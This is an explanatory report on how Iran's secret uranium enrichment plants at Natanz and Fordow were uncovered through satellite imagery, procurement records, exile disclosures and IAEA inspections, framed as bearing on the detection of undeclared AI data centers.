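# How Iran's Secret Enrichment Sites at Natanz and Fordow Were Found, and What They Teach About Hidden AI Data Centers

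## Uranium enrichment and what Iran had to declare

Natanz and Fordow are uranium enrichment plants in central Iran. Iran began building both without telling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material and plants. An Iranian exile group made Natanz public in August 2002, and Fordow became public in September 2009. Governments, inspectors and private analysts pieced together the history of both sites from several kinds of evidence, but much of the intelligence is still secret. The cases also bear on whether outsiders would notice a large AI data center that a government had chosen not to declare.

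The way uranium is enriched affects how hard an enrichment plant is to find. A state that hides a plant may or may not be breaking a rule, depending on what it has agreed to report and when.

### Enrichment and the gas centrifuge

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms that behave almost identically in chemical reactions but differ slightly in weight. More than 99 percent is uranium-238. The useful isotope is uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent and splits readily enough to sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Reactor fuel requires 3 to 5 percent and a bomb about 90 percent, according to Oelrich and Barzashka's *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, a primer from the Federation of American Scientists.

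The two isotopes are hard to separate chemically, so enrichment plants use their difference in weight. Workers first convert the uranium into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which becomes a gas when gently warmed. The UF6 then goes into a gas centrifuge, a thin cylinder that spins very fast inside a vacuum. The spin presses the heavier molecules a little harder against the wall, so the gas nearer the axis is slightly richer in uranium-235. A slow circulation along the cylinder increases the difference, and small scoops draw off richer gas at one end and poorer gas at the other.

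A single centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas at a time and raises the concentration only modestly, so operators pipe many together into a cascade. Machines in series raise the enrichment step by step, while machines in parallel increase the amount of gas that gets through. Iran's early standard cascade had 164 machines. Even with first-generation centrifuges, 30 to 40 steps in series are enough to reach weapon grade.

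The centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for bombs. Oelrich and Barzashka explain that a civilian plant and a military one differ only in how the operators pipe the machines together, and that a plant sized to fuel one power reactor could produce enough highly enriched uranium for about 20 bombs a year. The operators may not even need to change the piping, because they can run the plant's product through the same cascades again.

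They would also have a long head start. Beginning with fuel-grade uranium instead of natural uranium cuts the time to bomb-grade material by more than 65 percent, by the same primer's estimate. Counting atoms shows roughly why. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Reaching 4 percent uranium-235 means removing about 825 atoms of uranium-238, which leaves 7 useful atoms in 175. Going from there to 90 percent means removing only about 167 more. The count is crude, since some uranium-235 always leaves with the waste and the effort per atom is not constant, but it explains why foreign governments worry about plants that nominally make ordinary fuel.

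Centrifuge plants are also easy to hide. The older method, gaseous diffusion, needed thousands of steps, enormous buildings and so much electricity that the United States put its first plant in the Tennessee Valley, next to the hydroelectric dams. A centrifuge plant may need a tenth of the power. Per square meter, it uses about as much as a catering business, too little to stand out in a heat image. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas leaks out, and that gas is too thin to detect more than a few kilometers away. Oelrich and Barzashka conclude that little would distinguish a secret plant from any other large light-industrial building.

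Buying the parts is riskier for a state that wants to stay unnoticed. Centrifuge rotors are made from special aluminum alloys, a very strong alloy called maraging steel, or carbon fiber. The centrifuges' motors need unusual power supplies, and shaping the parts takes precision machine tools. These goods are rare enough in ordinary trade that governments can watch who orders them.

### What the safeguards agreement covers

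Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Each state sets the terms of inspection with the IAEA in a separate safeguards agreement. Iran's agreement took effect on 15 May 1974, and the IAEA published it that December as *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency*. It covers all nuclear material in all peaceful nuclear activities in Iran, and its sole purpose is to verify that none of this material goes into weapons.

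Iran keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors check them against their own measurements. They use seals and cameras to keep track of the material between visits. Under Article 30, the technical result for each accounting area is the amount of material unaccounted for, with a margin of error. Mines and ore mills are exempt. The full procedures start only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, or when Iran imports such material.

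Because the inspection system is built around nuclear material, it has gaps where there is none. A workshop that makes centrifuge parts handles no uranium, so Iran had no duty to declare one. The IAEA acknowledged this about a workshop in Tehran in *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). On routine inspections, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" in plants they already know about. The safeguards agreement also allows special inspections when the IAEA judges that it has too little information, but inspectors then need Iran's consent to visit further locations.

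This is why inspectors who measure a state's declared material can establish that it is where the state says it is, but not whether the state also has material or plants that it never declared. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and Relevant Provisions* (2007) reported that inspectors could verify that Iran had not diverted its declared material, but could offer no assurance that undeclared material and activities were absent. That caution was justified, since commercial satellite images described in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2009) indicate that construction was in progress at the Fordow site when the 2007 report came out.

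After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a large secret weapons program in Iraq. Annual inspections of the country's declared facilities had missed it almost entirely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, argued in 2026 that this happened because safeguards on declared material were never designed to reliably uncover what a state conceals.

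### When Iran had to report a new plant

Article 42 of Iran's safeguards agreement calls for design information on a new plant "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced." It leaves the exact deadline to the Subsidiary Arrangements, a technical supplement that Iran and the IAEA negotiated separately. From 1976, that supplement set the deadline at 180 days before nuclear material enters the plant, which was the IAEA's standard text until 1992. Under this rule, a state could excavate and build the halls and install thousands of centrifuges before it had to tell the IAEA about the plant.

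Building Natanz in secret did not in itself violate the rule then in force, though many accounts treat it as a violation. Albright and Hinderstein (2002) published satellite images of the site that December in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* and noted that Iran did not yet have to admit inspectors. When the IAEA listed Iran's failures in June 2003, it did not include the construction of Natanz. The listed failures concerned uranium, chiefly a shipment that Iran had imported in 1991 without reporting it, along with the later processing of that uranium and the places where Iran had stored and handled it.

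The old rule excuses Iran's years of secret building, but perhaps not the last few weeks before it declared the smaller of the two plants at Natanz. Iranian officials told the IAEA that this plant would start operating in June 2003, at first with tests of single machines. If those tests were to use UF6, Iran had to declare the plant 180 days ahead, by around December 2002, but it did so only in February 2003. The IAEA did not accuse Iran of missing this deadline.

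Modified Code 3.1, named after the clause of the Subsidiary Arrangements that it rewrote, replaced the 180-day rule. In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors asked states to adopt it. Many did, but Iran accepted it only on 26 February 2003, days after the IAEA's Director General had visited Natanz. The modified code requires a state to send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear plant or authorizes construction, whichever comes first. The state must then send further details as design, construction and commissioning proceed.

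Requiring early notice gives inspectors time to plan how they will monitor a plant. It also makes a violation easier to prove. Under the old rule, a photograph of a half-built enrichment plant did not show a violation unless the accuser could also show that uranium was inside or due within 180 days. Under the modified rule, the same photograph and evidence of the building's purpose are enough to show that a state has broken its duty to report. Any judgment of Iran's conduct therefore depends partly on which rule applied at the time.

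Iran went back to the old rule in March 2007. On 24 March the United Nations Security Council adopted a new resolution against its nuclear program. The next day, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran defiant as UN imposes further sanctions*, a government spokesman announced that the cabinet would suspend part of the arrangements with the IAEA until the Security Council handed Iran's case back. On 29 March Iran told the IAEA that it had "suspended" the modified code, which its parliament had never ratified, and would again follow the 1976 version. The IAEA replied that Iran could not do this alone. The text of Article 39 supports the IAEA's position, since it allows changes to the Subsidiary Arrangements by agreement between the two sides, without amending the treaty-level agreement. The IAEA also found no mechanism for suspending the arrangements. Iran has not accepted that reading, so the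 two sides disagree about whether it reported Fordow too late.

### The Additional Protocol

Requiring a state to report earlier helps only if it complies. The Iraqi case also led the IAEA's member states to seek better ways to find what a state leaves out. According to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, the existing agreements already allowed some improvements, including the use of satellite imagery and environmental sampling. But the IAEA needed a new legal text to get information about, and access to, every part of a state's nuclear industry, from the mines to the waste. Its board approved a model text in May 1997. A state that adopts this Additional Protocol declares far more about its nuclear activities and trade, and admits inspectors to many more places, sometimes at short notice.

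Even so, having the protocol in force does not guarantee that the IAEA will conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. For 2024, the IAEA counted 137 states with both a protocol in force and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the type Iran has. It reached that conclusion for 75 of them. For another 61, it concluded only that the material they had declared was in peaceful use.

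On 18 December 2003, Iran signed a protocol that gives inspectors extra access, but it has never ratified it. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, and again from January 2016 under its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers. Inspectors therefore lacked the extra access when Natanz became public in 2002 and when Fordow did in 2009. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped applying both the protocol and modified Code 3.1.

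| Period | Rule Iran followed for reporting a new plant | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 to 26 February 2003 | 180 days before nuclear material enters | None |
| 26 February 2003 to March 2007 | On the decision to build (modified Code 3.1) | Applied from December 2003 to February 2006 |
| March 2007 to January 2016 | 180 days before nuclear material enters; the IAEA considered modified Code 3.1 still binding | Not applied |
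| January 2016 to 23 February 2021 | On the decision to build | Applied provisionally |
| Since 23 February 2021 | Modified Code 3.1 not applied; the IAEA considers it still binding | Not applied |

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) describes Iran as the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement that does not apply the modified code. Inspectors have since also lost much of their ability to confirm what Iran has declared. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear plants in June 2025, and inspectors had not returned to any of them by November 2026, according to Reuters's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement to the IAEA's board, says the agency could draw no conclusion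 for 2025 about declared material that it had been unable to check. That material includes about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

### The kinds of evidence

Iran's declarations helped so little that outsiders had to rely on other evidence. Satellite imagery shows digging, buildings, roads and power lines, and can date construction to within months or better, but it rarely establishes what happens inside a building. Procurement records, such as orders, invoices and shipping papers, can link purchases of special steel or power supplies to a nuclear program, but often don't show where the goods ended up. Human sources, people with inside knowledge who talk to an intelligence service, an exile group or inspectors, can explain what a building is for, but outsiders often can't judge their access or motives. Intelligence services also intercept or steal messages and files, but governments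 seldom publish enough of this material for anyone else to check. Inspectors can take environmental samples by wiping dust from walls and equipment, and a laboratory can find single particles of uranium in the dust and measure their enrichment. At Natanz in 2009, such particles showed enrichment of up to 4.4 percent, consistent with Iran's declared ceiling of 5 percent, but inspectors had to be inside the plant to collect them.

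## Natanz, 2000 to 2002: how the site was found

On 14 August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exile group dominated by the Mojahedin-e Khalq (MEK), publicly named Natanz as a secret nuclear site at a press conference in Washington. By then construction had been under way for about two years, American analysts had probably been following it for more than half a year, and the IAEA already had the coordinates. The NCRI was probably not the first to find the site, and it may not have found it itself.

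### From purchases to a place

The evidence for when construction began is thin. The NCRI said in August 2002 that work had started two years earlier. The Carnegie Endowment's *Iran's Natanz Facility* (2003) also gives 2000, citing a fact sheet by the defense analyst John Pike.

Signs of an Iranian enrichment program go back to the early 1990s, when Iran repeatedly tried to buy balancing machines and diagnostic equipment in Europe, according to Western intelligence sources cited by the Carnegie Endowment. A centrifuge rotor has to be balanced very finely or it will wreck itself at full speed, so orders for balancing machines suggest that a country wants to build centrifuges, though they don't show where it would build them.

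The most detailed account of how the United States traced the program to Natanz appeared on 23 December 2002 in *NuclearFuel*, a trade newsletter. Unnamed Western officials told its reporter, Mark Hibbs, that analysts at US intelligence agencies and national laboratories had grown more certain over about a year that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. Some reactors suited to making plutonium require heavy water. The analysts worked partly from high-resolution reconnaissance images, and procurement information supported their conclusions. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, quoted the key passages in the Arms Control Wonk post *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006).

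If we count back from the date of Hibbs's article, the suspicions began to strengthen around the end of 2001. If construction did start in 2000, the Americans needed between one and two years to form a view of what the site was for. That is a long time given the size of the excavation, which Lewis calls two massive holes in the ground, but holes like these could have been dug for many kinds of facility. The Americans probably needed the purchasing records to see an enrichment plant as the likely explanation.

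Hibbs's sources said the IAEA received a limited part of the American findings, including precise coordinates for both sites, about six months before the article, which would be around June 2002. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) says the United States briefed the IAEA nearly three months before the press conference, which would be the second half of May. On either date, the IAEA knew where to look before the NCRI spoke. It assigned a handful of people in Vienna to study both sites on commercial satellite photos. The United States also briefed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the governments that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, that October, according to the headline of Hibbs's article.

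### What the exiles announced

Alireza Jafarzadeh, the NCRI's spokesman in the United States, presented the findings on 14 August. *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (2002) places the site 40 kilometers southeast of Kashan, on the old highway between Kashan and Natanz, across from the village of Deh-Zireh. He said the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI) was running the project and passing it off as a scheme to fight the spread of the desert.

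Jafarzadeh said the AEOI had told the governor's office in Kashan nothing about the site, which caused a serious quarrel, and that a deputy governor-general of Isfahan province came to visit and was not let in. The head of the AEOI, he said, traveled to Kashan every month to check on progress. He also said that all equipment for the site went through a front company called Kala-Electric, and he gave its street address in Tehran and the name of its director.

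Much of this was right. Private analysts were able to find the site from the directions, though they later called them crude. The AEOI was building there in secret. Kala-Electric was a real company, and its workshop in Tehran became important to the inspections of 2003. Washington was also seeing the same general pattern. That November, John Wolf, a US assistant secretary of state, told a newspaper that Iran was using false trading companies to acquire its nuclear fuel program, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA to Visit Two 'Secret' Nuclear Sites in Iran*.

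The NCRI was wrong about what the plant was for. Jafarzadeh's published text mentions neither centrifuges nor enrichment. According to Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002), NCRI officials told reporters that Natanz was a nuclear fuel production plant and research lab. Making fuel usually means pressing already enriched uranium into pellets and loading them into rods, which brings no one closer to bomb material. Kerr, in *Exiles and Iran Intel*, still calls the announcement "largely correct". His only reservation is that "nuclear fuel production" could mean something other than enrichment.

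The group repeated the error in a longer version issued in December 2002, which makes loose wording a less likely explanation. That version, the National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002), describes two halls of about 2.5 hectares each, 8 meters underground and protected by 2.5 meters of concrete. It puts the cost so far at 950 billion rials and mentions trips by company officials to China and India, but it still describes the site as being for producing nuclear fuel and supplying reactors. Whoever supplied this information knew the building well, but either did not know what would go inside or did not pass it on.

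Jafarzadeh was also wrong about the schedule. He expected the buildings to be finished within three months, but the main halls still lacked complete roofs the following February.

Later accounts often correct the NCRI's mistake without saying so. For example, a 2011 timeline in the Christian Science Monitor states that the exiles announced an underground uranium enrichment facility. Natanz turned out to be one, but the exiles had described it as something else.

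### Reading the satellite images

Four months later, the Institute for Science and International Security (the Institute), a private research group in Washington, publicly and correctly identified the site. David Albright and Corey Hinderstein used the NCRI's directions to search the archive of DigitalGlobe, a commercial satellite company, and found a picture of the site taken on 16 September 2002. CNN broadcast the images on 12 December. In the accompanying paper, Albright and Hinderstein judged that the site was unlikely to be a fuel fabrication plant. They thought it could be an enrichment plant, most likely one that used gas centrifuges.

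Hinderstein went a little further on television. CNN (2002) reported that she believed Natanz was an enrichment facility and "could be a centrifuge facility", and that US intelligence officials also thought it was an enrichment plant. Lewis credits her as the first person to publicly identify Natanz as a centrifuge site.

The Institute published a fuller analysis in March 2003, after buying a second image from that February. The table combines the features described in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003) with those that a State Department spokesman pointed out in *Briefing by Spokesperson Richard Boucher on Developments in Iran's Nuclear Program* (Boucher, 2002).

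| Visible feature | How analysts or officials read it |
|---|---|
| Two halls below ground level, each about 190 by 170 meters, with very thick walls | The main enrichment halls, built to survive air attack |
| A smaller buried building of about 7,700 square meters between or beside them | Services for the two halls |
| A service road leading down to the buried structures | A vehicle entrance, shaped to shield the plant from a direct hit |
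| Earth already covering some of the structures | An attempt to harden and hide the plant |
| Six large white-roofed buildings with no skylights or roof exhausts, and one air-conditioning system for every two | Centrifuge assembly and a pilot plant |
| A fence around the site and a high-security enclosure around the six buildings | A sensitive site, but not one specific to enrichment |

None of these features shows a centrifuge. The Institute identified the heavy water plant at Arak from photos alone, because the plant had a distinctive layout that Hinderstein's team could compare with plants in countries such as Pakistan. Natanz had nothing so recognizable, and according to the Arms Control Association, the Institute based its conclusion about that site on the images and unnamed "other sources". The March labels also partly reflect hindsight, because IAEA officials had by then been inside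 and seen the centrifuges.

The images were better evidence of the plant's size. The two halls together covered more than 60,000 square meters. Albright and Hinderstein allowed roughly one square meter per centrifuge and estimated that the halls could hold about 50,000. They assumed that each centrifuge could do up to 5 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year, for a total of up to 250,000. Iran said it wanted reactors with a combined output of 6,000 megawatts. Fueling those would take about 600,000 units a year, so Natanz was not too big for its stated civilian purpose.

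The plant was still large enough to worry about. By the same estimate, 10,000 units a year would produce enough highly enriched uranium for three weapons annually, so Iran could have used 4 percent of the plant for bombs and the rest to fuel power reactors. Floor space shows only how many centrifuges a building could hold, and press reports at the time gave a planned total of 5,000, a tenth of the Institute's figure. Albright and Hinderstein thought 5,000 might be an interim goal.

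### Who found Natanz first

The NCRI says it discovered Natanz. Jafarzadeh credited research by one of its committees, with help from the MEK's command inside Iran, and the group told reporters that it had sources in the Iranian government. Some senior Americans have appeared to agree. Kerr quotes President George W. Bush, who said in March 2005 that Iran's sites came to light "because a dissident group pointed it out to the world." Two years later John Negroponte, a former director of national intelligence, told PBS that opponents of the regime inside Iran had revealed them. Lewis (2007) notes in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* that Negroponte did not hold that office until April 2005. Both men were describing how the world learned of the sites, not what US agencies knew beforehand.

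Lewis's case against the NCRI depends mainly on Hibbs. Hibbs cited anonymous officials, but he published within months of the events and described a specific act, the handing over of coordinates, that the recipient could confirm or deny. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, confirmed the timing to the Associated Press that December. He also said of the newly published sites, "This is not a surprise to us," according to the Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran* (2003). ElBaradei had some reason to avoid seeming surprised, but no obvious reason to make American intelligence look good.

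Reuters, however, reported that the IAEA had not been aware of the sites when the exiles revealed them, and a US government editorial, VOA's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, said the disclosure had alerted the agency. Both statements are background in pieces about later events, and ElBaradei was in a much better position to know.

In a speech at Georgetown University, George Tenet, then head of the CIA, called it "flat wrong" to say that reports from the Iranian opposition had surprised his agency (Tenet 2004, *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction*). His statement is weaker evidence than it first appears. He did not name Natanz, said he could not go into detail, and dated the reports to "last year", which taken literally means 2003. He also had a reputation to defend. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Saw No Imminent Threat in Iraq* describes the speech as a hurried answer to David Kay, who had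 led the search for banned weapons in Iraq and had just told the Senate that prewar judgments were almost all wrong. Tenet was also disputing Kay's claim that developments in Iran had surprised the CIA.

Other officials have supported this account. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, said in March 2003 that the United States had shared intelligence with the IAEA. Intelligence sources told *Newsweek* in 2005 that policymakers had received the same information in classified form well before the exiles published it. All of these statements came after the press conference, and Lewis admits that we can't be certain until the records are declassified. Still, ElBaradei's confirmation makes it very likely that the United States had found Natanz before August 2002.

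### Where the exiles got their information

Lewis goes further and says that someone leaked the American findings to the NCRI, which then got the details wrong. He infers this from the timing and names no source for the leak. More reporting supports a different explanation, that Israel gave the group the information.

Shahriar Ahy, an exile who advised the monarchist leader Reza Pahlavi, told the journalist Connie Bruck in 2006 that the details had come from "a friendly government" and had reached more than one opposition group. *The Vanishing Laptop Scoop* (Porter 2008) reports that when Bruck asked whether he meant Israel, Ahy smiled and said the government did not want to be the public source because the information would be received better from an opposition group. Ahy would have known the exile circles well, but he also worked for a rival of the MEK and had little reason to let it keep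 the credit.

The remaining accounts come mostly from Israeli officials who did not give their names:

- Yossi Melman and Meir Javedanfar wrote in a 2007 book that senior Israeli intelligence officials had told them Israel knew of Natanz a full year before the press conference and kept quiet to protect its sources. As Porter relays it, this establishes only that Israel knew, and not that it told the NCRI.
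- Middle East Eye's *Guess who credits the Mossad with producing the 'laptop documents?'* cites another book, whose Israeli sources credit an officer of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, with the discovery. The book adds that the CIA seemed to believe that the Mossad and Britain's MI6 were feeding the MEK.
- ProPublica reported in 2025 that the Mossad discovered the plant in 2000 and tipped off a dissident group, which went public two years later. The article draws on interviews with ten present and former Israeli intelligence officials.

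These accounts are less independent than they look. Melman co-wrote both the 2007 book and the ProPublica article, and the officials belong to a service that benefits from the story. The dates also differ, since a year before the press conference would be 2001, not 2000. The ProPublica article adds that Mossad operatives walked around Natanz in double-soled shoes that picked up dust, and that tests showed enrichment well above 5 percent. If this happened, it was much later, because there was no enrichment plant there in 2000, and the IAEA found no uranium in the site's centrifuges as late as February 2003.

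The exiles' announcement doesn't establish where their information came from. They mentioned a quarrel with the governor's office in Kashan, which satellite images could not have revealed, so somebody had a human source or was listening to Iranian conversations. The MEK itself may have had a source, such as a builder or a local official, who might well know the thickness of the concrete but not the purpose of the halls. An intelligence service could equally have passed on a deliberately incomplete version. Wayne White, a former State Department intelligence official, told Porter that he doubted the MEK still had important sources inside the Iranian government, which makes outside help more plausible but doesn't indicate who provided it. Israel is the best-supported candidate, but no published document proves it.

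### The Khan network

Iran built its centrifuges from blueprints that Abdul Qadeer Khan provided, according to UN inspectors cited by ProPublica. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had worked for an enrichment firm in the Netherlands and later ran a network that sold enrichment technology to several countries. Anyone with access to the network could learn who was buying centrifuges.

Tenet said in his 2004 speech that American spies had penetrated Khan's network "through a series of daring operations over several years" and confirmed that it was delivering centrifuges. He listed Iran among the countries to which it had offered its goods. The journalist Ron Suskind reported in *The One Percent Doctrine* that US intelligence had recruited a member of the network, Urs Tinner, in the 1990s and left him in place to identify Khan's customers. Lewis thinks this access completes the explanation of how Natanz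 was found, because it means Washington already knew that Iran had a secret centrifuge program when it saw the digging there. That knowledge would also help explain why the Clinton administration worked so persistently to stop foreign help for Iran's uranium conversion plant at Isfahan.

Israel may also have contributed. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency relayed a *New Yorker* report that Israeli military intelligence had intercepted coded messages between Iran and Pakistan and passed the information to Washington. But Shabtai Shavit, who headed the Mossad until 1996, told ProPublica that although his service knew of Khan's travels in the region, it did not at first understand how important he was to Iran.

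None of these accounts establishes a connection between the penetration of the network and the site at Natanz. Tenet discussed Iran and Khan in separate parts of his speech, and Lewis's link between Tinner and Natanz is an inference. As late as May 2003, the Carnegie Endowment could describe a Pakistani origin for Iran's design only as speculation among US officials. Either the government was closely guarding what it knew, or it knew less than the later accounts suggest. Sources in the network could plausibly have told Washington what Iran was buying, but the only documented evidence for the location is the imagery that Hibbs describes.

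### Why the press conference still mattered

By the summer of 2002 the Americans had their assessment and the IAEA had the site's coordinates, but neither had said anything publicly. The United States was protecting its sources. On the day of the press conference, a State Department spokesman declined to comment because the exiles' claims involved intelligence matters. The IAEA could not easily question Iran about coordinates supplied in confidence without revealing that someone had been watching the site. It also could not simply demand access, because Iran did not yet have to declare the plant.

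After 14 August, ElBaradei could ask Iran about press reports. According to the IAEA's 2003 account, he did so in September, when Iranian officials came to Vienna for the agency's annual General Conference. Iran told the IAEA that it was building new facilities as part of a plan to develop a nuclear fuel cycle, the steps for producing reactor fuel and dealing with it after use. ElBaradei was due to visit Iran in December, but Iran asked to postpone the visit until February 2003 and, according to an IAEA official, gave no reason.

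The Institute's commercial satellite images then made it easier for the US government to discuss Natanz publicly, because it could do so without showing what its own satellites had seen. On 13 December, the day after the broadcast, the State Department's Richard Boucher described the service road, the buried structures and the earth cover in some detail, referring throughout to commercial imagery. He said that Iran had been caught building a secret underground site.

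Iran's ambassador to the United Nations told CNN that the country had no nuclear weapons program but gave no specifics about the two sites. A government spokesman said Iran had no hidden atomic activities, and in January the foreign minister argued that such sites would be impossible to conceal. Russia's atomic energy minister, whose country was building a reactor for Iran, said there was no proof of any violation. He was right, given what was public at the time and the reporting rule Iran still followed. Iran had by then acknowledged the sites and promised a visit. Senior IAEA officials visited the pilot plant at Natanz on 21 February 2003.

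## Natanz, 2003: inspectors test Iran's account

When ElBaradei visited Iran on 21 and 22 February 2003, Iran declared two enrichment plants at Natanz. The pilot plant was to hold about 1,000 centrifuges, and workers had already installed the casings for more than 100. The main plant was to hold over 50,000, close to what the Institute had estimated from the floor space. Natanz was further along than the IAEA had realized, as Kerr reported in *IAEA Presses Iran to Comply With Nuclear Safeguards*.

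That settled what Natanz was for, but not how Iran had learned to build centrifuges. If Iran had tested a centrifuge with uranium and not reported it, it would have broken its safeguards agreement, regardless of the rules on new buildings. Iranian officials maintained for eight months that they had never run such a test anywhere in the country.

### Why the denial seemed implausible

The officials said the program had begun in 1997 and had received no foreign help. They said engineers had worked from scientific publications and patents and relied on modeling and simulation. The engineers had also spun rotors at a university and at AEOI premises in Tehran, but without nuclear material, according to the officials.

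Spinning an empty rotor shows whether it holds together at full speed, but not how well it separates isotopes. To design a plant, engineers need to know a centrifuge's enrichment factor (the share of uranium-235 in the gas coming out divided by the share in the gas going in) and its separative output (how much enrichment one machine can do). When inspectors asked where Iran's figures for these had come from, Iranian officials said they came from an original centrifuge sketch and theoretical calculations.

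The IAEA sent a team of centrifuge experts to Iran from 7 to 11 June. According to the IAEA's August 2003 report, they recognized the machines at Natanz as an early European design. They also judged that nobody could have reached that level from open literature and simulations alone, without testing the process with UF6. A State Department official told Kerr that Iran's explanation was "extremely implausible" and had no precedent. The Acronym Institute's *IAEA Board of Governors Meeting, Vienna, June 16-20* reproduces a speech in which Kenneth Brill, the US ambassador to the IAEA, said Iran had a practical need to test its centrifuges before committing to a plant that must have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

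These arguments relied on how other countries had developed centrifuges, and they did not prove that Iran had done the same. Iran could have replied that it needed fewer tests because it was copying a proven design, but it would then have had to drop its claim that the program was homegrown.

### The uranium from 1991

Iran did have UF6 to test with. The IAEA had repeatedly asked another government about past shipments of uranium to Iran, and shortly before the February visit that government confirmed them. Iran then acknowledged that in 1991 it had received about 1,000 kilograms of UF6 and 400 kilograms each of uranium tetrafluoride (UF4) and uranium dioxide. It had not declared the material or the Tehran laboratory where it was stored. The IAEA's June 2003 report does not name the supplier, but a State Department official told Kerr that it was China.

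Iran said it had thought the shipment was too small to report. Its safeguards agreement sets a threshold of one "effective kilogram", a unit that counts natural uranium at a small fraction of its actual mass, so the 1.8 tonnes came to only 0.13 effective kilograms. The IAEA replied that Iran had misread the agreement. A state need not give notice before a shipment below the threshold arrives, but it still has to report the material.

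The UF6 had come in one large cylinder and two small ones. In March, inspectors found that one of the small cylinders was lighter than Iran had declared. Iranian officials said that 1.9 kilograms had escaped through leaking valves on the two small cylinders. In April they added that the leaks had been noticed only a year earlier, and by August they suggested that the gas had evaporated in a storage area where summer temperatures reached 55°C. The IAEA doubted this explanation on technical grounds and took samples where the cylinders had stood.

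The missing gas was less than 0.2 percent of the UF6 that Iran had imported. Iran could not convincingly account for it, and UF6 is the form of uranium that centrifuges enrich, but the loss did not show that anyone had put UF6 into a centrifuge. Inspectors could notice the loss only because they now knew about the shipment.

Checks on the other imported material disproved a similar denial. Iran was building a plant at Isfahan to turn uranium ore concentrate into UF6, and said it had never tested the difficult steps with uranium. In July 2003, laboratory analysis of samples from the 1991 material found UF4 made from depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. Iran had declared no such material. On 19 August it acknowledged that it had made UF4 in laboratory experiments, using depleted uranium that it had earlier written off as lost in processing. By 9 October it had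 admitted to making kilogram quantities of almost all the compounds important for conversion between 1981 and 1993.

### Getting into Kalaye Electric

If Iran had tested centrifuges with uranium before 2003, it probably had not done so at Natanz, which was still being built. The more likely place was the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, which the NCRI had called Kala-Electric and described as a front. It was a small complex that had been identified as a watch factory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says*. In February the IAEA told Iranian officials that open sources pointed to possible enrichment there. The officials agreed that the workshop had made centrifuge parts, which they had no duty to declare, but denied that it had handled nuclear material. Inspectors needed almost six months to get permission to take samples.

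| 2003 | What Iran allowed at Kalaye Electric |
|---|---|
| February | No visit and no sampling. Iran said only an Additional Protocol would oblige it to accept them |
| March | A visit to part of the workshop. Officials said one closed building was used for storage and that they had no keys |
| May | A visit to the whole workshop, but no sampling |
| June and July | No sampling, although the IAEA's board supported ElBaradei's request for it |
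| 9 to 12 August | Sampling |

Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of the AEOI, defended the refusal in June, calling the request "contrary to agreements" and the workshop "a non-nuclear location", according to the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Increases Pressure On Iran Over Nuclear Inspections* (2003). He had a legal point as long as the workshop had only made parts, but the inspectors wanted to find out whether it had done more.

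Earlier that month Aghazadeh had said that Iran had no sites left to declare. "In the era of satellites," he asked, "how could such huge facilities be hidden?" His point was reasonable for a plant the size of Natanz, but a satellite would have shown nothing unusual about a workshop in a large city.

The delay raised suspicion that Iran was removing evidence. In June, Brill asked ElBaradei to tell the board at once if inspectors saw any sign of attempts to "sanitize" Iranian facilities. When the inspectors returned to Kalaye in August, they found the premises considerably changed since their earlier visits. Iranian officials said they were turning a storage facility into a laboratory. The IAEA warned that the alterations could make its sampling less accurate.

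Iran had already made a more important change before any inspector arrived. It later said that it had dismantled the test equipment at Kalaye at the end of 2002, after the NCRI had published the company's address and while Iran was putting off ElBaradei's visit.

### How environmental sampling works

Inspectors wipe dust from surfaces because work with uranium releases tiny particles, and each one keeps the enrichment level of the material it came from. Analysts measure the particles one at a time, which can show that a building has held uranium at several enrichment levels. Measuring all the dust together could hide a few highly enriched particles in the average.

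The inspectors then compare the results with what the state has declared. If something doesn't match, they ask for an explanation and try to test it, often by sampling the supposed source. In one case, samples from the Tehran research reactor and a nearby facility contained depleted uranium not in Iran's inventory. Iran suggested that some of it might have come from shielded containers delivered from abroad. The IAEA compared the particles with samples taken in the countries concerned and agreed that the containers could have been the source.

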